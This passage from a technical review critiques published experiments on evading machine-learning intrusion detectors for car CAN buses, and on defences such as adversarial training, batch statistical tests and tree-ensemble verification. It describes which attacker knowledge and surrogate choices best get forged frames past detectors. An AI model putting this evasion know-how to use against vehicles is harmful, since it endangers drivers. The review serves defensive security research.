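The paper's discussion of this recording contradicts its results in two places. It describes CANdito as the only detector that no surrogate helped an attacker evade, yet CANdito's recall on forged gear readings fell from 1.0 to 0.14 in the grey-box test. For an attacker who has neither the detector's design nor its data, it describes the small autoencoder as a very good surrogate on gear readings and useless on engine speeds, but the results show the opposite. Until someone reruns these tests, claims about individual detectors on Car Hacking are unreliable.

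### Did the changes make attacks more conspicuous?

In some tests, the detector's recall rose after the attacker altered the frames. Longari and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows too little about the detector may make an attack easier to notice. If so, failed attempts at evasion would help defenders.

The clearest rises occurred in the change-to-minimum attack, and most of them have a simpler explanation. The study measures the size of an alteration by taking the largest change to any signal in a frame, as a share of that signal's range, and averaging this over all the malicious frames. When CANdito was the surrogate, the sign-based version of BIM found almost nothing to change, and the average rounded to zero. The predictors should then have performed as they did on the unaltered attack. They did so for continuous change but not for change to minimum:

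| Predictor | Continuous change: unaltered | Continuous change: after BIM | Change to minimum: unaltered | Change to minimum: after BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short LSTM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Long LSTM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Short GRU | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Long GRU | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

A mismatch in the data is the more likely explanation. The researchers may have measured the baseline on one set of attacks and the grey-box results on another set that was easier to detect. Large changes to a few frames are a less likely explanation. An average that rounds to zero could hide them, and one altered frame can affect a predictor's later verdicts, but the same surrogate and method had no effect on these predictors in the very similar continuous-change test.

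If so, the study understates the damage the grey-box attacker did. With the long LSTM as the surrogate, the L2 version of BIM reduced the short LSTM's recall on this attack to 0.33, which is a loss of 34 points from 0.67 but only 20 from the published baseline of 0.53.

The mismatch also produces one of the paper's general findings, that the average recall of the other detectors rose by 1.6 points when CANdito was the surrogate in the grey-box tests. The change-to-minimum attack accounts for all of that rise. Over the other six attacks, the average change was close to zero, so using CANdito as the surrogate neither helped nor hurt the attacker.

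The black-box results for change to minimum look wrong in a different way. In the other ReCAN tests, a surrogate with the same design as the target had no clear advantage once it had trained on separate data. For continuous change, for example, the L2 version of BIM with a short LSTM surrogate reduced the recall of all four predictors by 13 or 14 points. For change to minimum, the same combination reduced the short LSTM detector's recall by 35 points, but that of the other three by only 18 to 20. The short LSTM detector also lost 35 points when the attacker had full knowledge, so the researchers may have used a surrogate that was not independent of the target. The paper's highest black-box loss on ReCAN, 43 points, also comes from this attack and a surrogate with the target's design.

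A small part of the paper's explanation is correct. The small autoencoder missed almost every replayed payload, but it detected up to 7% of them after they had been altered using other surrogates, because the changes turned exact copies of genuine frames into slightly unusual ones. Altering replayed traffic can therefore make it easier to detect, but only slightly, since the detector still misses at least 93% of the frames.

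### How much partial knowledge helps

DeepFool caused average losses of 31 points with full knowledge and 10 with only the training data. This suggests that an attacker gains little from a leak of that data, which is roughly what Longari and colleagues conclude. The 2023 study had found the same for an attacker who knew only the design. Together, the results suggest that neither the design nor the data helps an attacker much without the other.

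However, these averages include surrogates that no sensible attacker would choose. On ReCAN, the small autoencoder and CANdito were both poor surrogates for predictors, and their results lower the average. A fairer comparison assumes that the attacker correctly guessed the general type of detector. It includes only frames prepared on one predictor and used against another, and leaves out the doubtful change-to-minimum results. In this comparison, DeepFool reduced recall by an average of 18 points, almost half the 39-point reduction it achieved with full knowledge.

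Attackers with partial knowledge sometimes did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. On injection replay, the long GRU predictor caught 69% of unaltered frames. Its recall fell to 30% when the attacker used a short GRU surrogate with the same training data, and to 22% when the attacker used the detector itself.

Cerracchio and colleagues had measured transferability more directly. In four of the five attacks, about 40% of the frames that evaded the long LSTM predictor also evaded the other predictors. In the fifth, masquerade replay, 18% did.

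Even the attacker without training data knew something about the defender's setup. Both parts of each recording came from the same car, and the attacker used the defender's procedure for working out which bits belonged to which signal. A surrogate trained on data from another car of the same model, with a different driver and equipment, might transfer less well. The black-box losses are therefore closer to a best case for the attacker than to a typical one.

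Keeping a detector's parameters secret would offer some protection if these results hold in practice. But a manufacturer would probably install the same trained model in every car of a given type, so an attacker who extracted it from one car would have full knowledge of the detector in all the others. Defenders should therefore plan for the white-box results and not rely on the extra protection seen in the black-box results, which one leak could remove.

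#### Knowing the coming traffic

The white-box attacker in these studies also knows what the silenced control unit would have sent and has time to query a copy of the detector before sending each frame. Messages on a real bus follow each other too quickly for such queries, so Cerracchio and colleagues and Longari and colleagues both tested whether sequences that evaded a predictor at one point in the recording would also evade it at another.

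Two of the twelve identifiers carried slowly varying signals, and for these the researchers found hundreds of points at which a prepared sequence might work. They found far fewer for the other ten, and reuse was reliable only where the preceding traffic almost exactly matched the original. Predictable signals helped the attacker in this test, although in the 2023 study the most rigid payloads were the hardest to alter. The test left out CanDito because too few sequences had evaded it completely.

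### How robust is CANdito?

CANdito's average recall of 0.71 against a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge, is the most encouraging result in the 2025 study, but it overstates the detector's robustness because another attack was often stronger.

Cerracchio and colleagues were the first to notice that frames prepared on another model can evade a detector more often than frames prepared on the detector itself. This happened in four of their five attacks on CANdito, using frames prepared on the long LSTM predictor. On injection replay, the direct attack reduced CANdito's recall from 0.73 to 0.66, while the transferred frames reduced it to 0.56. Similarly, in the 2023 results, CANnolo lost 6 points on replayed payloads when the attacker had full knowledge, but 30 points when the frames came from a small LSTM surrogate trained on other data.

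The same pattern appeared in 2025, when the best transferred attack against CANdito beat the best direct one for four of the five ReCAN attacks. The exception was masquerade replay, for which the direct attack reduced CANdito's recall from 0.36 to 0.12.

A black-box or grey-box attack that beats a white-box one is a standard sign that the white-box search has failed. Cerracchio and colleagues plausibly suggest that the search progresses slowly because CANdito rebuilds 40 frames at once, so any change to the input also changes the output the detector compares it with. An attack designed for this kind of model might do better, so the white-box result doesn't establish a worst case.

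An attacker with full knowledge can also train a surrogate, so the relevant figure for a defender is the detector's lowest recall on each attack across all evasion methods and surrogates. Averaged over the five ReCAN attacks, CANdito's recall falls from 0.66 on unaltered frames to 0.50 by this measure, while the four predictors fall from 0.56–0.60 to 0.15–0.20. CANdito is still clearly the most robust of the six detectors, but its 16-point loss is larger than the 5-point average loss in the published summary, which also includes Car Hacking.

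The comparison with the predictors may also be uneven, because the researchers seem to have counted frames for the predictors and windows for CANdito. In the 2024 study, each masquerade attack consisted of 3,000 forged frames, with 25 in each of 10 sequences for each of 12 identifiers. The predictors' recall figures fit that total. CANdito's figures for masquerade replay fit a total of 192, which is about how many separate 40-frame windows the 120 sequences would overlap. One correct verdict on a window covers many forged frames, so the two kinds of recall do not measure the same thing.

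Small differences in recall also look less meaningful when counted in windows. On masquerade replay in 2024, the transferred attack reduced CANdito's recall to 0.568 and the direct attack reduced it to 0.573, a difference of one window out of 192.

### When the surrogate is a different kind of model

The Milan studies tested only anomaly detectors. Zenden and colleagues studied transfer between more varied models, using traffic from a Hyundai Sonata in the Survival recording. They prepared all their altered messages on a neural network that reads one message at a time, then tried those messages on three other detectors: an ensemble of five conventional models that vote on each message, the convolutional network that reads identifiers, and the LSTM predictor.

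The altered messages reduced the performance of the ensemble and the convolutional network but not that of the LSTM. Flooding attacks transferred best. Altered malfunction attacks, in which the attacker forges frames with one particular identifier, had no effect on the other models. The convolutional network's score could not have changed, because the researchers altered only the payloads of those messages and the network doesn't take payloads as input. For the same reason, it would miss forged payloads sent under a normal pattern of identifiers, even without adversarial changes.

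The researchers attribute the LSTM's result to its use of relationships between messages, which the alterations left intact. They conclude that models trained on sequences can detect these evasion attacks. The experiment doesn't show that such models resist evasion in general, because nobody attacked the LSTM directly. The LSTM was also the weakest of the four detectors on unaltered flooding attacks and on the full mixture of attacks, so its performance had less room to fall there.

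The 2025 results from Milan help to separate the two explanations. Frames prepared on a single-frame model again hardly affected predictors tested on ReCAN, which lost less than 5 points in every attack except the doubtful change to minimum. But the same predictors lost up to 60 points when the attacker prepared the frames on the predictor itself, so a single-frame surrogate is a poor substitute for a sequence model. Zenden and colleagues planned to try other surrogates and altered sequences in later work.

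Their attacker also had more help than the threat model suggests. They trained the surrogate on the same portion of the recording as the targets, rather than on the detector's verdicts, so the attacker did not have to collect enough verdicts or cope with the detector's mistakes in them. The result therefore measures transfer between models trained on the same data, as Hossain and Moriano's 2026 test of tree models and the grey-box tests in Milan did.

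Aloraini and colleagues tested an attacker who starts with less knowledge. This attacker records traffic through the car's diagnostic port and trains a surrogate model on it, without access to the detector's training data or verdicts. Besides the drop for MTH-IDS, the altered frames reduced the reported F1 of the other target, a neural network, from 95% to 38%.

This drop is not comparable with the apparently much smaller black-box losses in Milan, because F1 also falls when altered benign frames cause false alarms. If the network's 95% comes from different test data, as MTH-IDS's starting figure did, its drop is also overstated.

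This result still matters for defenders because many people have the access it requires. Anyone who can plug a device into the diagnostic port can record traffic, and the recording alone was enough to build a surrogate that considerably increased false alarms.

### Querying the detector itself

An attacker who can observe a detector's outputs doesn't need a surrogate. *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025) tests such an attack on a random forest and two boosted tree models, including XGBoost, trained on the OTIDS recording. It uses ART's version of zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates a gradient by comparing a model's outputs on slightly different inputs.

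An earlier study by the same group, from 2024, found that ZOO reduced the accuracy of such models by about 70%. Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so the figure doesn't measure how many malicious frames would have escaped detection.

The 2025 paper instead measured how long attacks take. The researchers ran each attack for about five minutes on a desktop computer and estimated the time needed to produce 92,270 altered frames. With about 90 trees or boosting rounds, the estimates were roughly 33 hours for the random forest, 9 hours for XGBoost and 2 hours for the other boosted model. The number of trees affected the time for some models, and the researchers regard this effect as a possible defence.

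Thirty-three hours is about 1.3 seconds per frame, far too slow for an attacker to alter frames this way as they are sent. But this delay does little to protect a detector that labels each frame without regard to the surrounding traffic, because a frame that evades it once will evade it again later.

#### How realistic the access is

Barletta and colleagues call the scenario purely black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the model, but the attacker still has a great deal of access. After taking over one control unit, the attacker either breaks into the detector and obtains its label for every frame it processes, or takes over another module that receives the detector's verdicts. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in a follow-up study, *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*.

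Instead of querying the detector, an intruder inside it might do better to copy the model, which would give the attacker full knowledge of it, or to disable the detector, which would make evasion unnecessary. A query-based attack would more plausibly start with taking over a module that only receives the detector's verdicts, but this works only if the detector reports its verdicts to other modules. Every query the detector flagged would also add to the evidence of an intrusion.

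The choice of attack also depends on what the detector outputs. ZOO normally needs the model's score or probability for each label, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the label itself unchanged, so the attack has nothing to compare. A detector in a car might report only an alarm. A test that assumes label-only access should use one of the query-based methods that work with labels alone.

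The assumption is easier to defend if the attacker obtains a copy of the detector, for instance from a scrapped car, and queries it on a workbench where nobody sees the alarms. An evaluator who adopts this scenario should also run white-box attacks, since an attacker who owns the hardware may be able to extract the model. If the attacker is on a live bus, the evaluator should report how many queries each successful frame required and how many of them would have raised an alarm.

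## Experiments with retraining on perturbed examples

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed examples with their correct labels, is the most direct defence against evasion. In the published experiments, it made CAN detectors much better at catching the kinds of altered frames they had trained on. There is less evidence about other kinds of alteration, and some retrained detectors raised far more false alarms than before.

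### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on recorded frames small. In 2017, Madry and colleagues expressed adversarial training as two nested problems:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε) J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, J(θ, x + δ, y) is the model's loss on the altered frame x + δ, which keeps its correct label y. The maximum is the highest loss that any change δ within the budget ε can produce. E averages these worst-case losses over the frames and labels in the training data D, and the minimum is taken over the parameters θ to make that average as low as possible. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

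Finding the exact worst change for every frame would take too long, so training approximates it with an attack such as PGD. The loop has four steps for each batch of frames:

1. Hold the parameters fixed and attack the model in its current state.
2. Make the altered frames valid, for example by rounding bytes to whole numbers, and give them the labels of the originals.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered frames, usually together with the originals.
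4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, then attack the updated model with the next batch.

Each step of the attack requires another gradient calculation, so a ten-step attack makes training many times slower. Retraining does not make the finished detector larger or slower.

Another method is to generate one fixed set of altered frames against a trained model and retrain the model on it. This takes less compute than generating new frames throughout training, but the set goes out of date as the model changes. Suppose a detector recognises forged frames mainly by an unusual value in one byte, and the attack disguises that byte. After retraining, the detector might rely on a second byte instead. It would then catch all the old altered frames, but a new attack could disguise the second byte. Generating new frames throughout training would probably reveal this weakness, whereas a test on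 the old frames would miss it.

ART supports both methods. Its basic trainer attacks the model during training and replaces part of each batch, half by default, with altered frames. If the attack targets a different model, ART prepares the altered frames once, before training starts. Another trainer follows Madry and colleagues' PGD procedure. These trainers need a model with gradients, but an evaluator can use ART to generate a fixed set of altered frames and fit a tree model to it.

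Three studies of retraining on CAN data used other software. Zenden and colleagues adapted code from CleverHans. Marchiori and Conti (2024) used the Torchattacks library in *CANEDERLI*. Viti (2025) programmed the attacks from scratch for *Adapt or Get Schooled*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan.

### Retraining once

Zenden and colleagues used a fixed set of altered messages to retrain the three detectors that such messages had evaded: the single-frame neural network, the ensemble and the convolutional network. They tested the retrained detectors on a separate set of altered messages. Both sets were made with the same method on the original neural network. After retraining, the effect of the alterations was "nearly negligible", but the neural network's false positive rate rose slightly and the ensemble did slightly worse on unaltered messages. The researchers did not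 retrain their LSTM predictor, because most of the altered messages had not affected it.

This result supports only the researchers' conclusion that a defender who knows how the attacker alters messages can retrain a model to detect the altered messages. The researchers left attacks on the retrained models to future work. The test may also have been easy. In the flooding scenario, the method mostly altered the same two inputs, so a model could do well just by learning that pattern. The random split also allowed nearly identical messages from one attack to appear in both the training and test sets.

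Li and colleagues also retrained the existing LSTM classifier that reads ten-second windows. According to Longari and colleagues, FGSM and BIM had reduced its recall to as little as 2%, and retraining restored it to about 98%, close to its level before the attacks. This recovery applies to the same two attacks. In a test as small as the original one, 98% recall means about two missed windows, so a few more misses would change the figure noticeably.

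### Fine-tuning against training in a loop

Marchiori and Conti compared retraining on a fixed set, which they call fine-tuning, with their own version of the loop. They used the Survival recording of three cars and trained a simple neural network, a convolutional network and an LSTM for each car. The detectors classified each message as normal or as one of three types of attack.

For each batch, the training loop first trains the model on the original messages. It then attacks the current model with four methods (FGSM, FGSM with a random start, BIM and PGD) and trains the model on the perturbed messages. The perturbation budget starts near zero and grows during training, so the examples get harder as the model improves.

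The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three types of network. The white-box attacker has the target model and data from the target car, the grey-box attacker has one of the two, and the black-box attacker has neither.

| Training | Unaltered | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Loop | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

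Fine-tuning protected the detectors against altered messages but made them perform very badly on ordinary ones. The loop gave almost the same protection without that loss. The fine-tuning seems to have used only altered messages, which would explain the poor performance. A fairer comparison would have fine-tuned the models on a mix of altered and ordinary messages. One-off retraining did far less damage in the experiment by Zenden and colleagues.

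After retraining, the white-box attacker, who knew the most, unexpectedly did worst, and the black-box attacker, who knew the least, did best. One possible reason is that the white-box messages were out of date. The diagram of the experiment suggests that Marchiori and Conti tested the retrained models on the same 108 sets of altered messages they had generated against the original models. If so, the white-box attacker knew the original detector, not the retrained one. The black-box messages came from other cars, whose unfamiliar traffic could lower the detector's score even without alteration.

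Viti found more serious problems in the published code. Torchattacks expects every input to lie between 0 and 1 and forces its output into that range, but the code passed it identifiers, length codes and time intervals on their original scales. Torchattacks would therefore change an identifier of 300 to 1 or less, far more than the budget allowed. It could also turn payload bits into fractions. The code also converted hexadecimal identifiers to numbers by deleting their letters, so 1A2 and 12B would both become 12.

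No real bus could carry such messages. A retrained model could recognise many of them by their impossible values without becoming better at catching realistic evasions. The same faults may also have exaggerated the damage the attacks did before retraining. The comparison in *CANEDERLI* is therefore weak evidence about real traffic.

### A corrected test of two strategies

Viti, whose adviser was Longari, corrected these faults and compared two strategies against ordinary training. The "self-adaptive" strategy is the repaired loop, which attacks the model as it learns. In the "teacher-guided" strategy, an ordinarily trained teacher model generates the altered frames for a student model. The teacher stays fixed, which is meant to make training more stable. But the student never trains on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses, so this strategy is closer to retraining on a fixed set than to the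 min-max objective.

Both strategies give equal weight to the original frame x and its altered versions x′ₐ, one for each of k attack methods:

loss = [ J(θ, x, y) + Σₐ J(θ, x′ₐ, y) ] / (1 + k)

Viti used the same four attack methods as Marchiori and Conti, so the original example counts for a fifth of the loss. The attacks alter only the payload bytes of malicious frames and round them at every step. They leave benign frames unchanged, so this training doesn't directly protect against false alarms caused by an attacker.

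The experiment covered the three cars in the Survival recording, plus a Chevrolet Impala and a Subaru Forester from a newer public dataset, can-train-and-test. For each car, Viti trained a small neural network that reads single frames, and a convolutional network and an LSTM that read windows of 40 frames. Each was trained in three ways, which made 45 detectors. Viti then ran new attacks against every retrained detector. The training had included BIM and PGD, though with fewer steps, but not DeepFool.

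The next table averages the results over cars and attacks. "Direct" is the share of previously detected attack samples that evaded the detector after being altered to evade it. "Transferred" is the share of altered samples that evaded this detector, out of those that had evaded another detector for the same car.

| Detector | Training | F1 on unaltered traffic | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
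| Single-frame network | Ordinary | 0.51 | 11.5% | 86.9% |
| | Self-adaptive | 0.66 | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| | Teacher-guided | 0.60 | 23.0% | 51.2% |
| Convolutional network | Ordinary | 0.81 | 10.6% | 41.2% |
| | Self-adaptive | 0.83 | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| | Teacher-guided | 0.84 | 5.4% | 24.4% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.77 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| | Self-adaptive | 0.86 | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| | Teacher-guided | 0.86 | 4.5% | 20.8% |

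Retraining roughly halved the success rate of direct attacks on the convolutional networks and LSTMs. The rate fell in 18 of the 20 comparisons for individual cars. Average performance on unaltered traffic also improved. Viti suggests that training on small changes may reduce overfitting to the recording.

#### Why the single-frame network seems to get worse

Direct attacks on the single-frame network succeeded about twice as often after retraining. Viti attributes this mainly to how the test measures success. The ordinary network detected fewer attacks to begin with, and the test excluded the harder cases it had missed. On the Impala, the ordinary network detected no attacks, so it was excluded from the average, while the self-adaptive one detected a third of them and then missed nearly all of those once they were perturbed.

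This explanation fits the self-adaptive strategy, whose average falls to 8.6% without the Impala, below the 11.5% for ordinary training. It fits the teacher-guided network less well. That network also detected nothing on the Impala, but its high average comes mostly from the Forester, where direct attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 19% after ordinary training.

For a defender, the share of all malicious frames that the detector still catches under attack is a more useful measure than the attack success rate. On the Kia Soul, the ordinary network caught 54% of malicious frames when they were unaltered and about 53% under attack. The self-adaptive network caught 97% and about 90%. It was clearly the better detector, even though its attack success rate was higher, at 7% compared with 2%.

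The transferred rates have the opposite bias and make retraining look more effective than it was, because they include every altered sample that evades the target, even those it would have missed unaltered. The ordinary single-frame network for the Impala has a transferred rate of 100% because it never raised an alarm.

#### An attack that was not part of the training

DeepFool tests whether the protection extends to a method not used in retraining. The Hyundai Sonata results are the most informative, because every convolutional network and LSTM for that car detected all 1,098 unaltered attack windows. The published percentages imply that DeepFool evaded the ordinary LSTM in 445 of those windows, the teacher-guided LSTM in 190 and the self-adaptive LSTM in 99. Retraining therefore helped the LSTM against a new method, especially when the training examples came from attacks on the model itself.

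The convolutional networks did much worse. When Viti tested them on the 445 windows that had evaded the ordinary LSTM, the results were:

| Convolutional network | Windows that also evaded it | Share of all 1,098 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 402 | 37% |
| Teacher-guided | 385 | 35% |
| Self-adaptive | 357 | 33% |

Retraining made little difference here, yet the self-adaptive network had withstood every direct attack on this car, including DeepFool. As with CANdito, the direct search probably missed weaknesses, so withstanding those attacks is poor evidence that the network is robust.

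The size of the changes may have contributed to these evasions, along with the unfamiliar method. DeepFool's changes to these windows averaged about 30% of a byte's range, while training had used changes of up to 20%. BIM and PGD stayed within that limit, and none of the samples generated with them on an LSTM for this car evaded a convolutional network. Testing DeepFool within the same limit would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the size of the change.

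Hardened detectors also made better surrogates. Altered samples that evaded a self-adaptive convolutional network also evaded other detectors 56% of the time, compared with 30% for samples prepared on an ordinary one. A manufacturer that retrains its detector therefore still has a reason to keep the model secret.

The results for the Impala and the Forester depend on very few distinct malicious payloads. For each car and type of attack, can-train-and-test has two in the training data and two in the test data, each repeated many times. A detector tends to catch or miss all the copies of a payload, so millions of test frames give much less information than the same number of distinct payloads would.

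### The cost in false alarms

Longari and colleagues doubt that adversarial training suits cars. They argue that it may shift the decision boundary so that more normal traffic is flagged, and that the extra false alarms could make the detector unusable. They did not measure this effect, but their experiments suggest how it could arise. Some forged signals that evaded detection had moved very close to the values the genuine control unit would have sent, so training a detector to classify such frames as malicious could make it flag genuine frames too.

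Even a small rise in the false positive rate matters because a bus carries so many frames. On a hypothetical bus with 2,000 frames a second, nearly all benign, a rise of 0.1 percentage points after retraining would add 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false alarms every second, or 7,200 an hour. To keep false alarms to one an hour, the detector could flag at most one in 7.2 million benign frames.

F1 scores are too coarse to show whether retraining adds false alarms. In Marchiori and Conti's balanced test, where a quarter of the messages were benign, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would lower the average F1 by well under 0.001. The retraining loop could therefore have added thousands of false alarms an hour, even though they found that it preserved performance on unaltered messages.

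Viti published the full counts. Across the five cars, three types of detector and two strategies, retraining increased the number of false positives in 13 of 30 comparisons, reduced it in 10 and left it unchanged in 7. The table shows some of the largest changes in the false positive rate, which for the convolutional network and the LSTM is the share of normal windows flagged.

| Car and detector | Ordinary | Self-adaptive | Teacher-guided |
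|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Spark, single-frame network | 0.003% | 2.14% | 2.25% |
| Subaru Forester, convolutional network | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.95% |
| Kia Soul, single-frame network | 0.57% | 0.16% | 0.24% |
| Hyundai Sonata, single-frame network | 1.50% | 0.32% | 0.23% |
| Chevrolet Impala, LSTM | 7.51% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

The objection clearly holds for the single-frame network on the Spark, whose false positives rose from 2 to 1,568 out of 73,197 benign frames after self-adaptive training. On the invented bus, that would mean about 43 extra false alarms a second. For the Impala's LSTM, false positives fell from 10,347 to 129 out of 137,820 normal windows. Retraining doesn't always increase false alarms, but a good average can hide a detector that retraining has made unusable. The convolutional networks did worst on false positives, which rose in nine of their ten comparisons, though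 often by only one or two.

Part of the change on the Spark may come from the retrained detector being more likely to flag any frame. It also caught every malicious frame, up from 86%. Viti kept the alarm threshold at a score of 0.5 throughout. Raising it would reduce the false alarms but might also weaken the protection. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate and then measure how many altered attacks it still catches.

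These measurements only partly answer Longari and colleagues, whose six detectors are anomaly detectors, because the retraining experiments used supervised classifiers. Adding malicious examples would change how an anomaly detector trains and could affect its false alarms differently.

The tests are also too short to show that any of the retrained detectors would be acceptable in a car. The three LSTMs for the Sonata raised no false alarms in 1,575 normal windows of 40 frames, but the invented bus would produce that many windows in about half a minute. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.19%, or about 340 false alarms an hour. Even the LSTM for the Impala, which self-adaptive training greatly improved, would raise about 170 an hour unless the car combined several classifications before raising an alarm.

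## Experiments with other defences

Retraining prepares a detector for the kinds of alteration its developers anticipated, and it can cause more false alarms. Other defences leave the trained model unchanged and screen its inputs, prove limits on what an attacker can achieve, or add fixed rules. In most published tests on CAN traffic, the attackers did not try to get past the added defence.

### Testing traffic in batches

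*Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest Invehicle Network Intrusion* (Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for a random forest that several vehicles train together. Each vehicle trains part of the forest on its own data and shares only the resulting model, whose digital fingerprint is stored on a blockchain to reveal later tampering. This design gives some protection against poisoning but none against evasion, so the researchers added a statistical test that checks inputs before they reach the forest.

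The test compares a batch of incoming samples with a batch of known traffic. It measures the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = max over f of [ mean of f over the known batch − mean of f over the new batch ]

Here f can be any of a large family of smooth functions. If both batches come from the same source, every function in the family has about the same mean on both, and the MMD is close to zero. The test rejects a batch when chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, about one unaltered batch in 20 would fail, so a car that tested one batch a minute would raise about three false alarms an hour.

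The data came from the OTIDS recording. The forest takes in statistics about how often identifiers recur, such as their mean, spread and entropy, and labels each sample as normal, flooding, fuzzing or impersonation. Aliyu and colleagues altered these statistics, using other models to work out the changes, with four methods: FGSM, a saliency-map method that changes only the most influential features, and two attacks designed for support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees. The last two columns of the table give the share of altered samples that the forest recognised as adversarial after retraining.

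| Method | Forest's accuracy on altered samples | Batch size needed to detect them | Retrained on FGSM and SVM samples | Retrained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.9% | 50 to 100 | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| FGSM, smaller budget | 17.9% | Not detected | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| SVM attack | 20.6% | 50 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Decision-tree attack | 33.9% | 500 for flooding, otherwise not detected | 0.7% | 90.1% |
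| Saliency map | 97.5% | 50 to 500, impersonation not detected | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The forest's accuracy on unaltered samples was 97.5%. FGSM did just as much damage with the smaller budget, but the test no longer detected it. The decision-tree attack also did serious damage and mostly went undetected. An attacker who knew about the test could therefore avoid detection by choosing a smaller change, without doing less damage.

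However, the fall in accuracy overstates the number of missed attacks. Aliyu and colleagues report that FGSM made the forest label most samples as flooding. A fuzzing attack labelled as flooding counts as an error but still sets off an alarm. FGSM probably caused more false alarms and misclassified attacks than missed ones.

Batches on a real bus would also be harder to judge, because most of the traffic is benign. The test became much less reliable against the strongest version of FGSM when about 40% of the batch was benign, and against the SVM attack when the benign share passed 10%. Even when the test rejects a batch, it can't identify which samples were altered.

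#### Learning from what the test finds

To detect individual adversarial samples, Aliyu and colleagues retrained the forest with an extra "adversarial" class. A forest trained on FGSM samples with one budget also detected FGSM samples with smaller and larger budgets, including the budget the batch test had missed, but it detected almost none of the samples from the two attack methods left out of its training.

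These last results compare two different measures, although the paper presents them as large losses, with detection of the saliency-map samples falling from 97.5% to 0.1%. Before retraining, a sample counted as correct if the forest gave it its original label, such as fuzzing. Afterwards, it seems to have counted only if the forest labelled it adversarial. The retrained forest may still have labelled most of the saliency-map samples correctly as fuzzing or flooding, so the result doesn't show how many unfamiliar alterations would evade it.

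Training on all four methods raised recognition of the decision-tree attack to 90%, but overall accuracy fell to 63%, partly because the forest confused normal traffic with impersonation. Aliyu and colleagues recommend leaving out altered samples that closely resemble normal ones, arguing that these do little harm. Their own results contradict this for the decision-tree attack, which reduced the forest's accuracy to 34%.

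The proposed cycle, in which the test supplies new training examples, could also teach the forest to treat genuine traffic as adversarial. In the experiment, the researchers knew which samples they had altered, but in a car the test would supply whole batches, which could mix genuine and altered samples.

### Formal verification of tree ensembles

A verifier calculates whether any change within a budget could flip a verdict, whereas an attack only searches for one that does. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) uses VoTE, a verifier for tree ensembles from Linköping University. VoTE checks whole ranges of inputs at once. Suppose a tree labels frames as malicious when a certain byte is below 127.5, and a malicious frame has the value 126 there. If the budget allows changes of up to 2, the byte can be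 anything from 124 to 128. VoTE finds that both labels are possible in this range, so it splits the range and checks each part. The label is always malicious from 124 to 127 and always normal at 128. The model is therefore not robust at this frame, and 128 forms a counterexample region, a set of inputs that all get the wrong label.

If no such region exists, the frame is safe from every attack within the budget, but the proof applies only to that frame and trained model. A developer can report the share of test frames with a proof, but new traffic may contain frames that can't be proven safe. The proof also doesn't cover larger changes that keep the frame harmful.

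#### From proofs to a screening tool

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's prototype, Iceman, looks for altered frames instead of trying to make the model robust. They report that adversarial training made tree ensembles easier to evade, which they noticed during verification but give no figures for. Iceman uses VoTE to collect all the counterexample regions around the recorded frames, then measures how close each new frame is to these regions. If a frame is close enough, Iceman treats it as altered and reverses the detector's verdict. Security staff then see whether an alarm is probably genuine, and whether a frame that passed is probably an evasion.

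The experiments included two CAN recordings, Survival's from a Hyundai Sonata and CICIoV2024's from a 2019 Ford. Half of the test frames in each were altered. Iceman's final verdict was correct for 99% of the Sonata frames and 100% of the Ford frames, compared with 98% and 56% for a rival method, OC-Score. Building the regions took more than two hours per recording, but a developer only has to repeat this when the model changes.

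Several features of the test favoured Iceman. The researchers used VoTE, the tool that had built the regions, to help generate the altered frames. They also tuned the alarm threshold for the best result on each recording. An attacker who used a different method or a larger budget might produce frames that fall outside the regions.

A more basic problem is that the budget for the Sonata was only 0.015% of each feature's range. The smallest possible change to a payload byte is 1/255 of its range, or about 0.4%, and the smallest to an 11-bit identifier is about 0.05%. No real frame could have carried the alterations unless they affected a time value. The Ford budget of 0.5% was large enough to change some bytes by 1.

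Iceman's runtime check is also less certain than the proofs it is based on. Each counterexample region combines one range for every feature, but the published algorithm pools the ranges for each feature separately. If one region requires two bytes to be between 0 and 10, and another requires the same two bytes to be between 50 and 60, a frame with the values 5 and 55 matches the pooled ranges but lies in neither region.

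The paper reports that Iceman reduced the false alarms on the Sonata from 10,800 to 0, but also gives a false positive rate of 2%. The zero seems to cover only the original false alarms, not new ones created when Iceman reverses a correct verdict on a benign frame. If the 2% rate held on ordinary traffic, a bus with 2,000 frames a second would produce about 40 false alarms every second.

#### Certificates for neural networks

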